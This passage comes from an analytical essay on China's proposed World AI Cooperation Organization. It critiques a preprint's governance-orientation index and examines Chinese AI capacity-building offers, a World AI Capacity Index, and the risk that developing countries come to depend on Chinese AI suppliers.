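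They compared 15 international bodies and documents. For each one they judged how much emphasis it placed on several principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored how widely each body opens its membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for all states, and how much formal structure it has, from 0 to 5. These are nine of the 15 results:

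| Body or document | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
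| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Initiative are open to every state and also lean strongly towards sovereignty and development. Since the Initiative is only a declaration, Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation fills the position intended for WAICO.

The index exaggerates a real pattern. Three principles count as positive and two as negative, so the scale runs from −2 to +3. A document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, which looks like a lean towards China's side. The recommendation from UNESCO, a UN agency, is open to every state and scores exactly +1, only half a point from the Initiative. A different judgement on a single principle could put it in the supposedly empty corner. The researchers concede that other readers might score some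 cases differently, and they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

A high score also does not mean that a body neglects safety. The score would again be +2.0 if a coder gave WAICO's founding agreement full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for human rights, which are not among the purposes and functions that Magliveras lists.

The score for formal structure, by contrast, is out of date. A body earns one point each for a published charter, terms of membership, voting rules, a budget and a secretariat. In June WAICO had little beyond a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The agreement now supplies a charter, terms of membership and voting rules, which earn it three points, the same as the UN Global Dialogue. It also provides for a secretariat and a budget, and counting these provisions would give WAICO all five points, level with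 the EU AI Act. Three is the better score for now, because after the signing the founders were still settling the leadership and the Council had not yet set any contributions.

Guey and colleagues also made three predictions that others could use to test their account. They expected WAICO's members to be mainly developing countries outside Western-led bodies, and its founding documents to set no political or values-based condition for joining. They also expected its membership to overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD that requires a commitment to human rights and democratic values.

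All three predictions have largely come true. Most members are developing countries, and Article 10 opens WAICO to all states without criteria, although the Council must approve each application and could turn a country away for political reasons. Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the Global Partnership by 2024. But the predictions were fairly safe, since reports were already circulating about which regions China had invited. They would also have come true if Xue were right, because an organisation that helped the UN to spread AI in poorer countries would attract much the same members.

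The preprint is closer to Xue's position than the phrase "second pole" suggests. It considers whether WAICO will compete with Western clubs, complement the UN or coordinate the Global South. It describes WAICO as well placed to compete with the clubs, and calls a complementary role at the UN "plausible but not assured" because the two bodies could compete for the loyalty of developing countries. It argues that the evidence best fits coordination, with WAICO as "a caucus with an address" where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. This account is more convincing than Xue's because it explains why a body meant for practical action also has the job of building consensus on policy.

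### Whether other countries should join

The journal *Nature* told other countries in the headline of a 2025 editorial that they "must engage" with China on AI governance. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* makes a similar case. The US relies on fragmented rules and voluntary commitments, while China already requires safety checks before release and watermarks on AI-generated content. Many foreign companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, so Chinese practice affects them anyway. An international framework like the one for nuclear oversight could help governments check that everyone complies.

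Governments outside WAICO will have little say in the standards it adopts, which is a good reason to take part, at least as observers. The nuclear comparison is much less apt, because nuclear oversight depends on inspectors and WAICO's functions include nothing similar. WAICO also does not include the United States, and Xue says that perhaps only China and the US have the resources to develop large models. He told *People's Daily* that there was "little reason to expect more" from Washington on AI governance at present. If so, WAICO can do little about the loss of control that worries him most, beyond what China is willing to do alone.

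Some sceptics doubt that WAICO will be genuinely international. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state", and he expects newcomers to try to usurp a regulatory role that the UN has failed to perform. He also mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The preprint's scores show that the two share much of their outlook, but three BRICS members, India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, are not on SESEC's list.

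SESEC raises the most serious doubt, which is whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Most of WAICO's members have limited technology of their own, and the organisation reminds SESEC of the Belt and Road Initiative. Members could adopt Chinese-led standards without any pressure from Beijing. A government that uses WAICO's platform to find a supplier may well end up with a Chinese one. Once its ministries run on Chinese systems, Chinese technical standards become the cheapest to adopt, and the Council would be aligning rules that purchasing decisions had already determined.

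In his interview, Xue readily accepts that Chinese companies will gain from work abroad, and says that the benefits "flow both ways" because other countries will develop new uses for AI that China can learn from. He thus answers the charge that China hides its commercial interest, but not the concern about standards. His defence of WAICO's relationship with the UN does not address that concern either, because WAICO could support every UN resolution on AI while its members came to depend on one country's technology.

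## Building AI capacity in the Global South

China was offering to help developing countries build AI capacity two years before it founded WAICO. It sponsored a resolution on the subject, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution does not commit any government to spend money. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai see such resolutions as a sign that capacity-building is now part of the competition between great powers over the international agenda.

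China published its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All the same year. China Daily's *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) describes the plan as a set of practical measures for carrying out Xi's 2023 Initiative. In May 2025, China and Zambia hosted a meeting at the UN for an informal "Group of Friends" on capacity-building. *China upholds fair, inclusive AI development of world* (He, 2025) reports that representatives of more than 70 countries attended, including France and Brazil.

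Premier Li Qiang launched the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in New York that September. It is named after "AI+", China's domestic policy of building AI into every sector of the economy. According to China Daily, the initiative calls on all countries to do the same, with help for developing countries.

Xi made the most specific offers on 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO agreement was signed. According to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), China will provide 5,000 training places over five years and supply MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, to 30 countries. It will also set up AI cooperation centres with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the main bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries.

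The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year. If China gave places only to the 28 countries that founded WAICO with it, each would get about 36. The training could still make a difference if the trainees were regulators or university teachers who passed on what they learned.

The centres may struggle to get funding. Tsinghua I-AIIG wrote in November 2025 that ASEAN, the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS concentrate on capacity-building but lack funds and infrastructure. China Daily's report of Xi's speech gives no budget for the centres. Sharma and Munga (2026) write in *South-South AI Collaboration*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the results of earlier cooperation between developing countries were uneven and depended on steady funding and adaptation to local needs.

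### The case for putting development first

Liang explained the AI+ Initiative to Chinese readers a few days after its launch. In China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), he named five priorities:

- public well-being, especially through education and health care
- technological progress, with advanced generative models remaining "a shared resource"
- industrial uses that are affordable and work on a large scale
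- culture, including respect for different languages and traditions
- talent, which he called the decisive factor in AI and said was unevenly distributed

He argued that past industrial revolutions succeeded because people widely adopted new technologies, not just because they invented them. He takes the same view of AI in China. "In China we define AI as an enabler to improve existing industry," he said in an article excerpted on the website of the Institute for AI International Governance, giving health care, energy and agriculture as examples.

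Liang's most concrete point is about language. Many AI systems learn mainly from English text, so they tend to work less well in languages with little written material online. Chinese companies have had some success with these languages. They helped Laos develop the first large language model for Lao in 2025, and an Ethiopian delegate at WAIC told *People's Daily* that Chinese AI was useful because it supported Amharic. But Chinese text can't replace Lao or Amharic text any better than English text can. Progress depends on collecting good material in each language, and Liang did not say who should pay for that or who would own the results.

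Xiao argues more broadly that many countries in the Global South need AI for health care, education and farming more urgently than debates about governing frontier models, the most advanced ones. A health ministry with too few doctors has good reason to agree. But frontier models can also harm countries that had no part in building them. For example, a hospital that has just moved its records online is an easy target for AI-driven cyberattacks. These attacks rose by 89% in 2025, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* ("Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 released").

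Xiao also cites a finding from the UN's scientific panel that the AI divide is increasingly about who has the capacity to shape AI's future, and less about who has access to it. This sets a higher standard for China's offer, because cheap access to a Chinese farming app would narrow the gap in access but do little to help countries shape AI's future.

### Xue on applying AI

Xue argues that countries unable to build large models can still innovate. In the interview that Pekingnology translated, he described advancing the technology as the first half of AI's progress and applying it across industries as the second. He said every country has possible uses for AI, and that working out how to apply it "offers tremendous opportunities for innovation".

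Chinese companies would learn from new uses abroad, and they could also grow by installing AI systems and building infrastructure there "according to market principles". Xue thus presents capacity-building partly as business. This may make it last longer than charity, since companies have a reason to stay, but it may also lead them to pass over countries too poor to pay.

In a speech published the same week, and also translated by Pekingnology, Xue showed how difficult the second half can be. Outside a few sectors, he said, successful large-scale adoption of AI "remains the exception". He compared AI with the car, which was a toy for the rich until Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, governments built roads, and fuel stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws followed. In his view, AI needs equivalents, including computing centres, electricity and networks, rules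 on data and liability, and organisations willing to redesign how they work.

Xue's comparison makes his hopes for the Global South look optimistic, though he was not speaking about the Global South when he made it. The International Monetary Fund's scores for AI readiness average 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries, according to *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026). In Xue's terms, the poorest countries have a few cars and hardly any roads. Reliable electricity or a workable data law might help them more than another AI model would.

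### The World AI Capacity Index

Xue presented a consultation draft of I-AIIG's World AI Capacity Index in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. The draft defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. Its six dimensions are knowledge creation, technology diffusion, value generation, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning. The first three mostly concern developing and using AI, and the other three mostly concern governing it. The index's main novelty is that it combines these two subjects, which most rankings treat separately.

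Using data from 92 countries, the institute found large differences in capability. AI was developing faster than governance in many countries, and regulatory institutions and participation in international standards were uneven. The institute recommended that countries make their rules more compatible and share more capacity.

I-AIIG's announcement gives no country scores and does not explain how the index weights the six dimensions. The weights matter because a single total can hide the problem a government needs to fix. If all six counted equally, a country that scored 80 on the first three and 40 on the last three would average 60, the same as a country that scored 60 on everything, although only the first country would have a serious gap in governance. I-AIIG said in November 2025 that such an index should show whether a country had strong technology and weak regulation or the reverse.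 Publishing the six scores separately would do this.

The index covers about twice as many countries as two other Chinese rankings released at WAIC, but fewer than half of the UN's members. The poorest countries tend to publish the least data, so the index probably omits many of those that capacity-building is supposed to help most.

One of the other rankings, from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, had more encouraging results. It found that developing countries were catching up with developed ones in the number of large models and advanced AI degree programmes. Liu Yin's newspaper report on the ranking partly credits the 2024 UN resolution and China's capacity-building plan. These may have helped, but the report does not compare countries that received Chinese help with those that did not. The number of models also shows little about whether people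 use them.

Judging by their names, none of the six dimensions in I-AIIG's index covers who controls the technology. A country that rented all its computing power and models from abroad could score well if it used them productively.

### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Several people who welcome China's help also worry about dependence. CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026) reports that Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, told a WAIC side forum that the Global South must stop being a passive consumer of foreign technology. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the opening ceremony that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

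Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan, described the danger to *China Daily* in more detail. Developing countries produce valuable data but often send it abroad for processing because they lack computing power. Rich countries could end up controlling the main models, while poorer ones only adapt them or build small local versions. Jiang regarded this as a hierarchy that merely looks like a division of labour. He was criticising the Global North and cited ChatGPT as an example, but Xue describes much the same arrangement, in which China and the United States build the large models and everyone else applies them.

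Xue came closest to addressing this when *People's Daily* asked him whether AI companies should pay the people whose data they use. He replied that data, unlike oil, does not run out, and that the wealth from AI should not go only to the companies behind it. His point about wealth addresses Jiang's concern about who can afford to process the data, while his point about supply does not. But Xue did not suggest how to share the wealth, and he was talking about companies and their users, not countries.

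His argument about mutual gain does not settle the matter either, because a contract can benefit both sides even when only one of them could leave it without serious harm.

In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a team led by another Fudan researcher, Yao (2026), proposed a different kind of help, moving cooperation from "technology transfer" to "capacity co-building". The Chinese original uses the blunter "technology export" for the first term. The team argues that buying equipment, accessing platforms and attending short courses are not enough, and that countries also need their own computing infrastructure, data rules, language models and safety-testing tools to avoid new forms of dependence. If China's 5,000 training places turn out to be for courses of a few weeks, they will be the kind of help the team considers inadequate.

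The same report praises Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack AI ecosystem", meaning national control from the hardware up to the applications. Yet a Malaysian company runs part of this system on Chinese chips and models from DeepSeek, and the national platform uses adapted models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Malaysia may well control its data, but it would still need China for replacement chips and better models.

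The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) has also looked at infrastructure, in *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025), whose title resembles the Fudan team's idea. But sharing infrastructure does not in itself prevent dependence, and the World Economic Forum (2026) has raised the possibility that AI infrastructure will create new dependencies instead of global inclusion. The risk depends largely on who owns and maintains a shared data centre and whether the supplier can cut off a country after a political quarrel. Xue's remark about market principles suggests an ordinary sale, in which the buyer and supplier would settle these questions by contract.

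Cai and Guan recommend "non-lock-in" clauses for such contracts, which would presumably let a government move its data and services to another supplier. They also argue that inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and get computing power, not just taking part in negotiations. India and Brazil have large markets and could probably insist on good terms, but Fiji would find it harder.

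The best reply to the dependence objection is that the usual alternative is worse. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, so customers abroad can use them only as long as the company allows. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a government can download one and run it on its own machines without permission. Having a second supplier also gives poorer countries more bargaining power with the American companies.

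However, running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 35 AI processors with 80 gigabytes each. According to China Daily, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has said that Africa has fewer than 1,000 such processors for training AI. Smaller models need far less hardware, but a government that wanted the best model would probably have to rent computing power from a foreign company, and would then depend on that company instead.

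Open weights may also become harder to get. Chinese government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download their models, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). These were only discussions, and they are in tension with a plan for international AI cooperation that China's main planning agency and other departments issued on the day of Xi's speech. The plan promised to promote open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

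A ban would stop people from getting newer models, though those they had already downloaded would still work. Countries that had built public services on Chinese models would have to keep using ageing ones, pay for access on the supplier's terms or rebuild the services with another supplier.

Xue, Liang and Xiao do not appear to have responded publicly to the reported talks, or to the wider objection that China's help could make countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. Liang said in September 2025 that advanced models should remain a shared resource, which would count against a ban, but this was about eleven months before Chatham House drew attention to the talks.
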